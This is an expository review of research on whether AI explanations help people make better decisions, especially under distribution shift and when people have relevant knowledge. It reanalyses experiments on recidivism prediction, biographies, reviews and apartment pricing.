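# When Explanations Help: Distribution Shift and Human Knowledge in AI-Assisted Decisions

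## What it means for an explanation to help

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer accepts or overrides the recommendation. The model may also supply an explanation, which is an account of what lay behind its answer in that case. Researchers in explainable AI hoped that explanations would help people tell sound recommendations from mistaken ones, because a person who saw that the reasons made no sense would know to be sceptical. Years of experiments, at first mostly with simple classifiers and paid online participants and more recently with language models, have mostly not supported that hope.

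A loan application can illustrate the main kinds of explanation. A feature-attribution explanation shows which parts of the input weighed most in the prediction, such as 40% for the applicant's credit score and 25% for the size of the loan. (In a text, these are usually shown as highlighted words.) A rule-based explanation gives the rule that applied, such as refusing a loan if the credit score is under 620 and the instalment exceeds a fifth of monthly income. An example-based explanation shows a similar past application alongside the present one. A counterfactual explanation shows a similar application that would get the opposite answer, such as the same borrower asking for $3,000 less. A natural-language rationale justifies the recommendation in a sentence or two. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*,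 studied a less common kind, the predicted outcome, which is an estimate of how many dollars the lender would earn or lose with each choice.

### Explanation benefit and what people mistake for it

Explanation benefit is the accuracy of people who see the AI's prediction and its explanation, minus the accuracy of people who see only the prediction, on the same cases. If one group scores 74% with explanations and a comparable group scores 70% without them, the benefit is four percentage points.

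*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines help more generally, as the "behavioral value" of an explanation, which is the causal effect of giving people the explanation on the quality of their decisions. This measure can weigh a missed tumour more heavily than a needless biopsy, whereas accuracy counts both errors equally. The paper also proves that an explanation would add nothing for a perfect statistician who already had the model's input and output and knew how they relate to the truth, because explanation methods work only from that input and output. Any benefit to real people must therefore come from their failure to make full use of the information they already have.

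Much of the early evidence that explanations help came from comparing assisted people with people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such results. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with a model's help, while the model alone scored 87.0%. Some of the gain, perhaps all of it, came from the model's predictions, and measuring how much would require a group that saw predictions without explanations.

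Performance is complementary when a person and a model together are more accurate than either is alone. The accuracy gain is the team's accuracy minus the model's, which was −12.4 points for the hotel reviews. Both measures are relevant to whether to keep a person in the process at all, but they don't show what the explanation contributed, because a team can be more accurate than its model without seeing an explanation.

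People who see explanations often follow the model more, but whether that is a success depends on which answers they follow. Over-reliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a 2025 paper, uses "over-reliance" only for people who first had the right answer and gave it up for the model's wrong one. This leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway, so rates under the two definitions are not comparable.) Jakubik and colleagues show that the overall rate of agreement reveals little about accuracy. If a model is right in 66.7% of cases and people accept its answer in 66.7% of cases, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3%, if they reject only right answers, to 100%, if they reject exactly the wrong ones.

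Even when an explanation really does improve people's decisions, the improvement can come from deference. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. People who see only its predictions accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They decide 68 cases correctly, 56 by accepting right answers and 12 by rejecting wrong ones. If an explanation merely makes the model look impressive, so that people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, they decide 74 cases correctly, 64 by accepting and 10 by rejecting.

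The explanation benefit is six points, but people tell right answers from wrong ones no better than they did without explanations. They accept right answers 30 points more often than wrong ones in both cases. Instructing people to always follow the model would have raised accuracy more, since the model is right 80% of the time. In general, if acceptance rises by *d* on right and wrong answers alike, accuracy on a yes-or-no task changes by *d* × (2*m* − 1), where *m* is the model's accuracy. The extra acceptance has no effect on accuracy when *m* is 50% and lowers it when *m* is below 50%.

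Schoeffer and colleagues describe the same effect in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. People who "blindly" adhere more to a model can raise their expected accuracy without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separately computes what people lose by following the model at the wrong rate and what they lose by failing to distinguish one case from another.

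### The missing benefit

An explanation gives people information they could, in principle, use to catch a model's errors. Puzzlingly, they rarely seem to do so, even in experiments that reward them for it.

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment so that people could beat the model. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, and answered multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers picked cases on which the model was about as accurate as unaided people. The model scored 84% on 50 reviews of each kind, while people in pilot runs scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On 20 logic questions, the model scored 65% and people scored 67%. The study had 1,626 crowd workers, about 100 in each condition. They learned after every case whether they had been right. On the review tasks,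 extra bonuses began above 90% accuracy, so participants could not earn them by simply copying the model.

One group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, one type of explanation highlighted words supporting the predicted verdict, and another highlighted words supporting each verdict. A third type highlighted words supporting the predicted verdict and added the opposing highlights only when the model's confidence was low. For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared short written arguments, drawing on a test-preparation book.

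On beer reviews, unaided people in the main study scored 82%. With the model's answer and confidence, they scored 89%, five points above the model, so the teams achieved complementary performance. With highlights for the predicted verdict, they scored 88%. On the other two tasks, teams also beat both people and the model, and explanations added nothing detectable. A rough 95% interval for the difference highlights made on beer reviews, calculated from the reported spread of scores, runs from about −2.5 to +0.6 points, so a benefit of any practical size is unlikely on that task.

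The averages hid the fact that, on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Book reviews were an exception. Accuracy on the model's mistakes there was about 5% better than with confidence alone, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves. Poor highlights do not seem to be the whole problem, because accuracy on the reviews did not significantly improve when one of the researchers chose the phrases by hand, although 70% of participants on the beer task called the assistance useful, against 57% of those who saw only confidence. Because the baseline group saw the model's confidence, the experiment measures what explanations add to the answer and confidence together, which is a harder test than the strict definition of explanation benefit requires.

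Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Measured by Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of person and model (*g* = −0.23). Teams beat both when people outperformed the model (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the model when it outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Whether the model gave an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into that question.

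That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The meta-analysis compares experiments that included explanations with other experiments that did not, and these differ in tasks, people and models. It does not measure the benefit of explanations within each experiment and then average the results. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so explanations could still help in some settings and hurt in others.

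Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, searched the same 74 papers for one such setting. They checked whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. In conditions with explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better of the person and the model (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), though it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback, so the pattern is a correlation. The estimates also compare teams with their better member, which doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback throughout, and their teams beat both the person and the model with or without explanations.

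Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, synthesized research on generative AI separately, using AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of person and model (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). But the researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons, and deferring to a good model inflates improvement over unaided people.

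Fewer direct tests have used recent models, but their results lean the same way as those of older tests. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict either whether a person earned above a threshold or whether a student passed a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o, already an older model when the results came out, supplied predictions that were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also read a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (*p* = 0.44). They followed the model more often with neutral narratives than with the prediction alone. Because the model was usually right, this should have raised their accuracy a little. It did not,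 possibly because acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some conditions more, according to an exploratory analysis.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports much the same result from a study in which each participant answered alone, then saw the prediction, then the explanation. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy to 49.8%, but adding the explanation raised only confidence (*p* = 0.960 for accuracy). People may be slow to revise an answer they have just given, so this design could understate the effect of an explanation shown with the prediction.

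One positive result contrasts with these. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations improved decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable loss in people's readiness to override wrong advice. The effect is small, and the interval for the pooled estimate extends down to zero, but it would still be too strong to conclude that explanations never help.

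### Two conditions, and how to test them

If the average benefit of explanations is near zero, this may be because most experiments tested them in settings where they could not help much. Researchers have proposed two conditions under which explanations should help more.

One is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution; cases from a different one are out-of-distribution. A model tends to make more mistakes on the latter, and the hope is that explanations will expose them. The other condition is that the person knows something relevant that the model lacks, either about the task in general or about the case at hand. (Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), put the weight elsewhere, on whether the explanation lets a person check the answer.)

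The claim about shift is that explanation benefit is greater on shifted cases than on familiar ones. The claim about knowledge is that explanation benefit is greater for informed people than for uninformed people. Each claim is about a difference of differences, so an experiment must report four accuracy figures to test it.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% on familiar cases to 60% under distribution shift, while the human-AI team's falls from 75% to 62%, with or without explanations.

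| | Familiar cases | Shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 60% |
| People shown the prediction | 75% | 62% |
| People shown the prediction and explanation | 75% | 62% |
| Accuracy gain (team minus model) | −5 points | +2 points |
| Explanation benefit | 0 | 0 |

The team now outperforms the model, but so do the people without explanations, because the model got worse faster than the people did. Explanation benefit is zero in both columns. Someone who saw only the groups with explanations might credit the explanations, so readers need both baselines to interpret the best-known experiment on shift, which used recidivism cases and short biographies. Comparisons of experts with novices can mislead in the same way. A radiologist who outscores a student when both see an explanation would probably also outscore the student when neither sees one.

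Deference can distort this test as well. The explanation discussed earlier, which makes people accept ten percentage points more of the model's answers, right and wrong alike, raises their accuracy by six points when the model is 80% accurate and by two when shift brings the model down to 60%. The difference of differences is −4, although people's ability to spot an error has not changed. An explanation that makes people accept ten points fewer of the model's answers, again right and wrong alike, lowers their accuracy by six points on familiar cases and two on shifted ones, a difference of +4. That result would appear to support the shift hypothesis, even though the explanation lowered accuracy on both kinds of case and helped nobody find a mistake.

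## Familiar and shifted inputs: the argument and its main experiment

A model learns from past cases and then makes predictions about new ones, which can differ from the old. Statisticians describe the difference using p(*x*), how often each kind of input *x* occurs, and p(*y*|*x*), how likely each outcome *y* is for a given input. Their product is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and a distribution shift is any change in it between training and use.

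*Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not, as when shoppers buy different things in different seasons while fraudsters behave as before. In label shift, the proportions of the outcomes change, as when fraud is much more common in the transactions a model screens than in those it was trained on. In concept shift, the same input comes to predict a different outcome. For example, if thieves who used to test stolen cards with small purchases switched to large ones, a run of small purchases would no longer be a sign of fraud.

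Real shifts usually mix these. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that learned to predict employment from census data in West Virginia. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. To find out why such a model gets worse, they compare the training population *P* and the new population *Q* through a third distribution, *S*, made up of inputs common in both. Write *L*(*A*, *B*) for the model's average error on inputs from *A* when outcomes follow the relation found in *B*. Then

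*L*(*Q*, *Q*) − *L*(*P*, *P*) = [*L*(*S*, *P*) − *L*(*P*, *P*)] + [*L*(*S*, *Q*) − *L*(*S*, *P*)] + [*L*(*Q*, *Q*) − *L*(*S*, *Q*)].

The first bracket measures the harm from meeting more of the inputs that the model already predicted poorly. Maryland might have more people of this kind. The second measures the harm from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, as similar people might have different chances of a job in Maryland. The third measures the harm from inputs that were rare or absent in training, as Maryland might have groups that West Virginia lacks.

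These causes differ in what a person could notice. Under pure concept shift, nothing about the inputs looks unusual. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models that make predictions from tables of data, simulates this by scrambling which label goes with which kind of case. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of ten datasets an automatic shift detector performed about the same as it did with no shift. A monitor would need the true outcomes to do better.

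An explanation cannot help here by itself either. It depends on the model and the input, which have not changed, so a person would see the same explanation before and after the shift. Only someone who knew from another source that the world had changed would have reason to object. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that this kind of change, known as concept shift, is the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real datasets.

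### The argument from shift

Suppose a model has learned from defendants aged 25 and over that people with few prior arrests tend to comply with the terms of their release. A court uses it on a 19-year-old with one arrest. The model predicts that he will comply, and the explanation highlights his short record. A person who realizes that a 19-year-old has had little time to build up a longer record can give the prediction less weight. Without the explanation, that person might not have known that the prediction relied on the number of arrests.

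For explanations to help more on cases like this than on familiar ones, five things have to be true:

1. The model makes more mistakes on shifted inputs.
2. People's knowledge carries over to those inputs better than the model's does.
3. The explanation exposes a pattern that no longer applies.
4. People notice that it no longer applies.
5. They override the model where it is wrong and leave it alone where it is right.

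The explanation plays no part until the third premise, so the first two could raise the accuracy gain under shift on their own.

It is well documented that models make more mistakes under shift, although how many more varies. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, reports that these models also often fail to recognise unfamiliar data and make highly overconfident predictions about it. This gives the argument some of its appeal, because an explanation might provide a warning that the model's stated confidence does not.

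The claim about people's knowledge is convincing for some tasks. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs has to do the same with cartoons, which people can do without practice. It is much less obvious that people know how 19-year-old defendants differ from 40-year-old ones. If a shift brings in more cases that are hard for the model, those cases may also be hard for people.

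People's strengths relative to a model can also change from one subject to the next. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses some topics to fit a formula for combining human and AI estimates, then applies the formula to a topic left out of the fitting. On some left-out topics the formula did worse than one fitted to the topic itself, and on others it did as well or better. The paper concludes that the relationship between human and AI judgments can vary in ways that are hard to anticipate, so a person who usefully corrects a model on familiar cases may not do so on new ones.

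Whether an explanation can expose a broken pattern depends on the kind of shift. Under label shift, a single case may show no broken pattern, because only the overall rate of fraud has changed and the reasons for suspecting a particular transaction are as good as before. Even if people do see something wrong, they still have to be selective about which predictions they doubt, rather than more suspicious of all of them.

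### Liu, Lai and Tan's experiment

The best-known test is *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021). They objected that researchers in earlier experiments had split a dataset at random into training and test cases. A random split guarantees that the test cases resemble the training cases, which creates the best conditions for a model and leaves people little to contribute. They expected people to be better at spotting a wrongly generalised pattern when the cases were unlike the training data. Their hypothesis concerned accuracy gain rather than explanation benefit.

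The study used three tasks, each with its own dataset. ICPSR, a dataset from the US Department of Justice, covers 40,551 defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, by being rearrested or by missing a court date. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants, and participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In both tasks, participants saw seven facts about each defendant, including age, race and criminal history. BIOS contains 205,360 short biographies from the web, and participants judged whether the subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

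Each task used a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each fact or word. To create a shift, the researchers withheld part of the data from training. They trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over and the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were the shifted cases. They trained the BIOS model on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were the shifted cases. They also balanced the outcomes in the test data, so guessing would score 50% on the recidivism tasks.

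Explanations came in two forms. A static explanation coloured the facts or words that counted for and against the prediction. An interactive one also let participants alter a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change. Participants first worked through a few training examples and then judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases chosen at random. There were six conditions, with 216 paid online participants in each, or 1,296 per task:

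| Help during training | Help while deciding |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Prediction and static explanation | None |
| Prediction and interactive explanation | None |
| Prediction and static explanation | Prediction and static explanation |
| Prediction and interactive explanation | Prediction and static explanation |
| Prediction and interactive explanation | Prediction and interactive explanation |

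Participants in the top row had no help at any point. Their accuracy, next to the model's on the same cases, was as follows.

| | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, familiar cases | 68.4% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| Unaided people, familiar cases | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| People minus model, familiar cases | −7.5 points | −5.5 points | −20.6 points |
| Model, shifted cases | 55.0% | 56.1% | 76.6% |
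| Unaided people, shifted cases | 55.9% | 54.5% | 68.4% |
| People minus model, shifted cases | +0.9 points | −1.6 points | −8.2 points |

On familiar cases, participants did worse than the model in every condition of every task (*p* < 0.001). They also did worse in every condition on shifted biographies, but did about as well as the model on shifted recidivism cases. The accuracy gain was above zero in four of the six ICPSR conditions and one of the six COMPAS conditions, but none of these gains was statistically significant, so no condition showed complementary performance. The experiment's main finding is that the gap between participants and the model was smaller on shifted cases than on familiar ones in nearly every condition.

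Liu and colleagues then measured how often participants gave the same answer as the model. They did this in all six conditions, including the three in which participants could not see the model's answer while deciding. The patterns differed by task.

| | Agreement with wrong predictions, shifted compared with familiar | Agreement with right predictions, shifted compared with familiar |
|---|---|---|
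| ICPSR | Lower in all six conditions | Lower in all but the unaided condition |
| COMPAS | Lower in three conditions | No significant difference |
| BIOS | No significant difference, except in the unaided condition | Higher in five conditions |

The gap closed in ICPSR because participants repeated fewer of the model's mistakes, and in BIOS because they contradicted fewer of its right answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that people were less sure of themselves when a biography was very short, and so were more willing to go along with the model. This can't fully explain the BIOS result, since agreement with the model's right answers also rose among people who never saw them.

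Interactive explanations did not detectably change accuracy compared with static ones, on either kind of case. Nor did they make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. In ICPSR, participants who had interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group. Participants in the recidivism tasks still found the interactive version more useful. When asked which facts had influenced them most, those who had used it named age and type of offence more often in ICPSR, and race and sex more often in COMPAS. Liu and colleagues worry that letting people experiment with a defendant's details may have reinforced existing biases, though they describe this part of the study as exploratory.

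### Why the gap narrowed

None of the six conditions gave people a prediction without an explanation. Liu and colleagues note this in a footnote and refer readers to earlier work on what explanations add. Comparing participants who had help while deciding with those who had none therefore measures the combined effect of prediction and explanation. In BIOS, that effect was positive on familiar cases, but the model was about 20 points more accurate than unaided people on those cases, so its predictions alone might have produced the same improvement. In the recidivism tasks, the type of help had no significant effect on accuracy for either familiar or shifted cases.

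The results for unaided participants fit even less well with the idea that explanations narrowed the gap. In ICPSR, people who had seen neither predictions nor explanations went from 7.5 points below the model to 0.9 points above it, because their accuracy fell by 5.0 points while the model's fell by 13.4. In BIOS, the gap between the model and unaided people shrank by 12.4 points, with the model losing 7.5 and people gaining 4.9. So most or all of the narrowing could have happened without any explanation. People who had trained with interactive explanations and then decided with no help on screen had the largest accuracy gain on shifted ICPSR cases.

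In ICPSR, agreement with wrong predictions fell in all three groups who could not see the model's answers, including the group that never saw one at any stage. These people can't have been overriding the model's answers; their mistakes coincided with the model's less often. Such a fall therefore doesn't by itself show that people are catching the model's errors.

On familiar ICPSR cases, people were no more likely to agree with the model when it was right than when it was wrong. If unaided participants agreed with it at the same rate *a* in both cases, their accuracy must satisfy 0.684*a* + 0.316(1 − *a*) = 0.609, which puts *a* at about 80%. People and the model apparently relied on much the same cues, such as a record of missed court dates, which would explain why they so often misjudged the same defendants. When applied to an age group absent from its training data, the model presumably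 began to make mistakes that people didn't share. That would lower agreement on wrong predictions even if nobody noticed anything wrong.

The COMPAS results leave a little more room for an effect of explanations, but they are reported inconsistently. Liu and colleagues write in the main text that the gap narrowed significantly in every COMPAS condition, but according to the figure caption, the unaided condition was an exception. (The text and caption also differ on whether unaided people agreed more often with right COMPAS predictions than with wrong ones on shifted cases.) The caption may well be correct about the gap, since unaided participants closed it by only 3.9 points, the smallest change of the three tasks. If so, the narrowing was clear only among people who had received some help. Unaided participants were also the only COMPAS group whose own accuracy fell significantly on younger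 defendants.

Even on this reading, the explanations may not have caused the difference. Practice could account for it, and so could seeing the model's predictions. All five groups that received help worked through five or six training examples and learned the true outcome of each, whereas the unaided group had only two examples. Two of the five received help only during training. Also, a significant result in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

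### Choices that widened the model's drop

Liu and colleagues chose shifts that would greatly reduce the model's accuracy, so that any change in people's behaviour would be visible. They considered splitting the data by sex or gender but dropped the idea because it changed the model's accuracy by only about one point in ICPSR and three in BIOS. For ICPSR they split the defendants by age instead, comparing three ways of doing so and choosing the one with the biggest accuracy gap. They then drew 180 familiar and 180 shifted cases for the experiment with each of five random seeds, and kept the draw with the largest gap between the model's accuracy on familiar and shifted cases.

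Several points of the model's 13.4-point fall in ICPSR may be luck that the researchers selected for in that last step. For a model that is right about 60% of the time, accuracy on 180 random cases has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 5. The largest of five such differences is on average 1.16 standard errors, or roughly six points, above the typical one. People tend to fail on the same cases as the model, so the selection would have lowered their accuracy too, but by less. Some of the narrowing between them and the model therefore probably also comes from this selection.

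These points don't invalidate a study of how people behave when a model does badly. But the model's drop in accuracy is part of the set-up, so we can infer little from it about how much a typical model's accuracy would drop in practice.

Another drawback of the recidivism split is that younger defendants were also harder for people to predict. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so people and the model are best compared by the share of their advantage over guessing that each lost. In ICPSR, unaided people fell from 10.9 points above chance to 5.9, losing a little under half of their advantage, while the model lost nearly three-quarters. In COMPAS, people lost 55% and the model 61%. This gives some support to the idea that human knowledge carries over better, but the difference in COMPAS is slight. In both tasks, people ended up only a few points above chance, so they had little knowledge with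 which to judge an explanation.

The kind of shift the age split produced is also unclear. The model may have failed because its training data included no defendants under 25, or because the same criminal record means something different at 19 than at 40. Cai and colleagues' method separates these possibilities by comparing inputs that both populations share, so it cannot be used here, where the two populations have no ages in common. The difference matters because an explanation that highlights a short record can reveal that a learned pattern no longer holds only if short records predict different outcomes for young defendants.

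Short biographies raise a different difficulty. They give people and the model less information, yet unaided people did better on them, perhaps because a two-line biography tends to get straight to the person's job. The model adds up evidence word by word, so it had less to add, but "surgery" points to a surgeon in a short text as much as in a long one. The model's rules had not obviously stopped applying, so it is hard to see what the highlighted words could have revealed.

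### Which premises survive

The model erred more on the shifted inputs, as the researchers had arranged. The results support the premise that people's knowledge carries over better than the model's clearly in BIOS, moderately in ICPSR and barely in COMPAS. The experiment doesn't test whether the explanations exposed a failed pattern or whether people noticed one, because the researchers didn't ask participants to identify such a pattern and made no comparison that isolates the effect of the explanations.

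The only direct evidence of what people notice in explanations comes from a small pilot study in which 15 participants, mostly students, thought aloud as they worked. They objected to explanations that seemed odd. One could not understand why the ICPSR model associated violent offences with keeping to the terms of release, and expected the opposite. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pattern may be real, since people charged with serious crimes have more to lose by misbehaving. Another participant rejected a prediction because they considered drug offences minor. Both compared the model's reasons with what they knew, which is how people should use explanations according to the argument from shift. But a clash with their expectations is not a reliable sign that a pattern has stopped working.

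As for overriding the right cases, the results are discouraging. In ICPSR, every group that had received help, in training or while deciding, agreed less often with the model's right answers under shift as well as with its wrong ones. Only the unaided group agreed less with the wrong answers and not detectably less with the right ones. On shifted ICPSR cases, moreover, people who could see the predictions and explanations agreed with more of the wrong predictions than unaided people did. Some of that is to be expected whenever people see a model's answer, and without a group that saw the answer alone there is no way to tell whether the explanations made it better or worse. (Fok and Weld would expect little from them in any case, as they class this recidivism task among those in which explanations do not let people check an answer.)

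### The missing cell

Adding a seventh group would be a simple way to fill the gap in the design. This group would see the model's prediction but no explanation, either in training or while deciding, and would judge the same familiar and shifted cases. It should be compared with the group that saw static explanations throughout, and both should get the same training examples. If the argument from shift is right, explanations should help more on the shifted cases than on the familiar ones.

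A group of 216 might be too small, however. With ten cases of each kind per person, it would produce 2,160 decisions on familiar cases and as many on shifted ones. If those decisions were independent, the difference between the benefit of explanations on familiar cases and their benefit on shifted cases would have a margin of error of about four points. Where explanations have helped in recent experiments, the benefit has been two to four points, so the experiment could easily miss a realistic effect of shift. A better test would have several times as many participants, finalise the cases before anyone looked at the model's score on them, and use a shift that breaks a pattern people can recognise without making the task harder for them.

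Lai and Tan also co-wrote the study that comes closest to filling the gap, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a model to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, then used it both there and on Reddit, where it performed much worse. Each of the 240 online participants wrote a list of at least ten keywords instead of judging comments one at a time. The system would act on the model's prediction only if a comment contained one of those keywords. Before choosing a keyword, participants could search the comments and see the model's predictions for them.

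One group saw only the model's predicted labels, another also saw highlighted words in each comment, and a third saw the labels, the highlights and a list of the words the model relied on most often overall. A fourth group wrote keyword rules without the model. The measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. On both sites, every group that used the model achieved higher precision than the model alone. On Wikipedia, explanations made no significant difference. On Reddit, highlights made no significant difference either, but participants who also had the word list wrote sets of rules with lower precision than participants who saw only labels (*p* = 0.028).

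Lai and colleagues suggest that the list steered people towards words that were common but unreliable on Reddit, such as one everyday swear word. Their figures don't support that example, since 58.6% of participants chose the word both with the list and with labels alone. Other words may have caused the harm. The only detectable effect of explanations was harmful and appeared on the shifted data, which is the opposite of what the argument from shift predicts. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed smaller benefits. Writing rules in advance is also a different task from deciding whether one prediction is right, and participants may have used the explanations more for keyword ideas than to check the model. They did write rules faster with the list.

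For language models, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes the necessary comparison group, participants who saw only the model's solution, but does not test distribution shift. It separates the results by how familiar each problem was to the participant. People who said they could not solve a problem did much better with a reasoning trace, a summary of it, or arguments for and against the answer than with the solution alone. But a problem can be new to a person and routine for a model, or the reverse. Developers of language models seldom publish their full training data, so outside researchers usually cannot tell which questions are out-of-distribution. To make the same comparison under distribution shift, researchers would need a model whose training data they control, as Liu and colleagues had.

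## Unusual cases, misleading shortcuts and warnings about shift

Liu and colleagues measured the combined outcome of several steps, so we can't tell from their results where people went wrong. A person may not notice that a case is unfamiliar, may notice but not understand why this makes the model's answer unreliable, or may understand and still accept the answer. Other experiments have looked at these steps more closely, and much of the trouble seems to start with people not noticing that a case is unfamiliar.

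### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 paid online participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and a price predicted by a linear regression. The model was a black box to some participants, while others saw its weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers also varied whether the model used two of the facts (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, but tuned both versions to give the same rounded price for nearly every apartment.

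These experiments include black-box groups for comparison, which the recidivism and biography experiment lacked, so they do measure how much explanations help. They measure it in dollars of error instead of the share of right answers.

Seeing the simpler model's two weights helped participants in the first experiment understand it, and they guessed its predictions better than the other groups did. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, and their own estimates were no more accurate. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who saw all eight weights did worse than the rest. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model.

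The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real listing with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers made up the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The simpler model's weights made it worth about $640,000 more than a one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet, and anyone who saw the weights could work out where the difference came from. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not predict the direction of the result in the first experiment, because understanding a model might help people correct it or make them more willing to follow it.

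People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw only the prediction (*p* = 0.003). Their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment were also less accurate (*p* < 0.001), although the groups did not differ detectably in how far they departed from the model's price. These two results are hard to reconcile, because a guess that lies between the true price and the model's price gets closer to one by as much as it moves away from the other. People who had no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

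So the explanation benefit was about zero on ordinary apartments and negative on unusual ones, the reverse of what the argument from shift predicts. The made-up apartment has no true price, so calling the benefit negative there assumes that the model's price was too high. That assumption seems safe for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

The other experiments changed the procedure to find out why.

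| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the workings on estimates for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Closer to the model's wrong price (*p* = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, nearer the US median | Closer to the wrong price (*p* < 0.001) |
| 3 | 999 | People priced every apartment before hearing of the model | No detectable effect (*p* = 0.847) |
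| 4, no message | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's price first | Closer to the wrong price (*p* < 0.001) |
| 4, with message | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | No detectable effect (*p* = 0.996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a screen full of numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants first looked at each apartment without any numbers from the model, and the harm disappeared. But they could also see their own first guess when they gave their final one, which could have held their estimates down. To separate these explanations, the fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's price, so they had no earlier guess to anchor on, and the harm came back.

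### What drawing attention to the oddity did

In the fourth experiment, the researchers used a red message to warn people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and to ask them to take this into account. They showed it for the three-bathroom apartment and for an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Under the model's weights, the second apartment would be priced about $260,000 higher than an ordinary one-bathroom apartment more than twice its size.

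The message moved people's estimates further from the model's on both apartments (*p* < 0.001). Among people who saw it, those who also saw the workings no longer did detectably worse than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the message neutralised the harm, but their tests support this better for one apartment than for the other. They tested the effect of the workings separately with and without the message, but did not report testing whether the two effects differed. If the estimates were about equally spread in all four groups, the reported statistics imply a clear difference for the 726-square-foot apartment (*p* of about 0.01) but not for the 350-square-foot one (about 0.19). On the smaller apartment, people who saw the workings still tended to stay closer to the model, even with the message.

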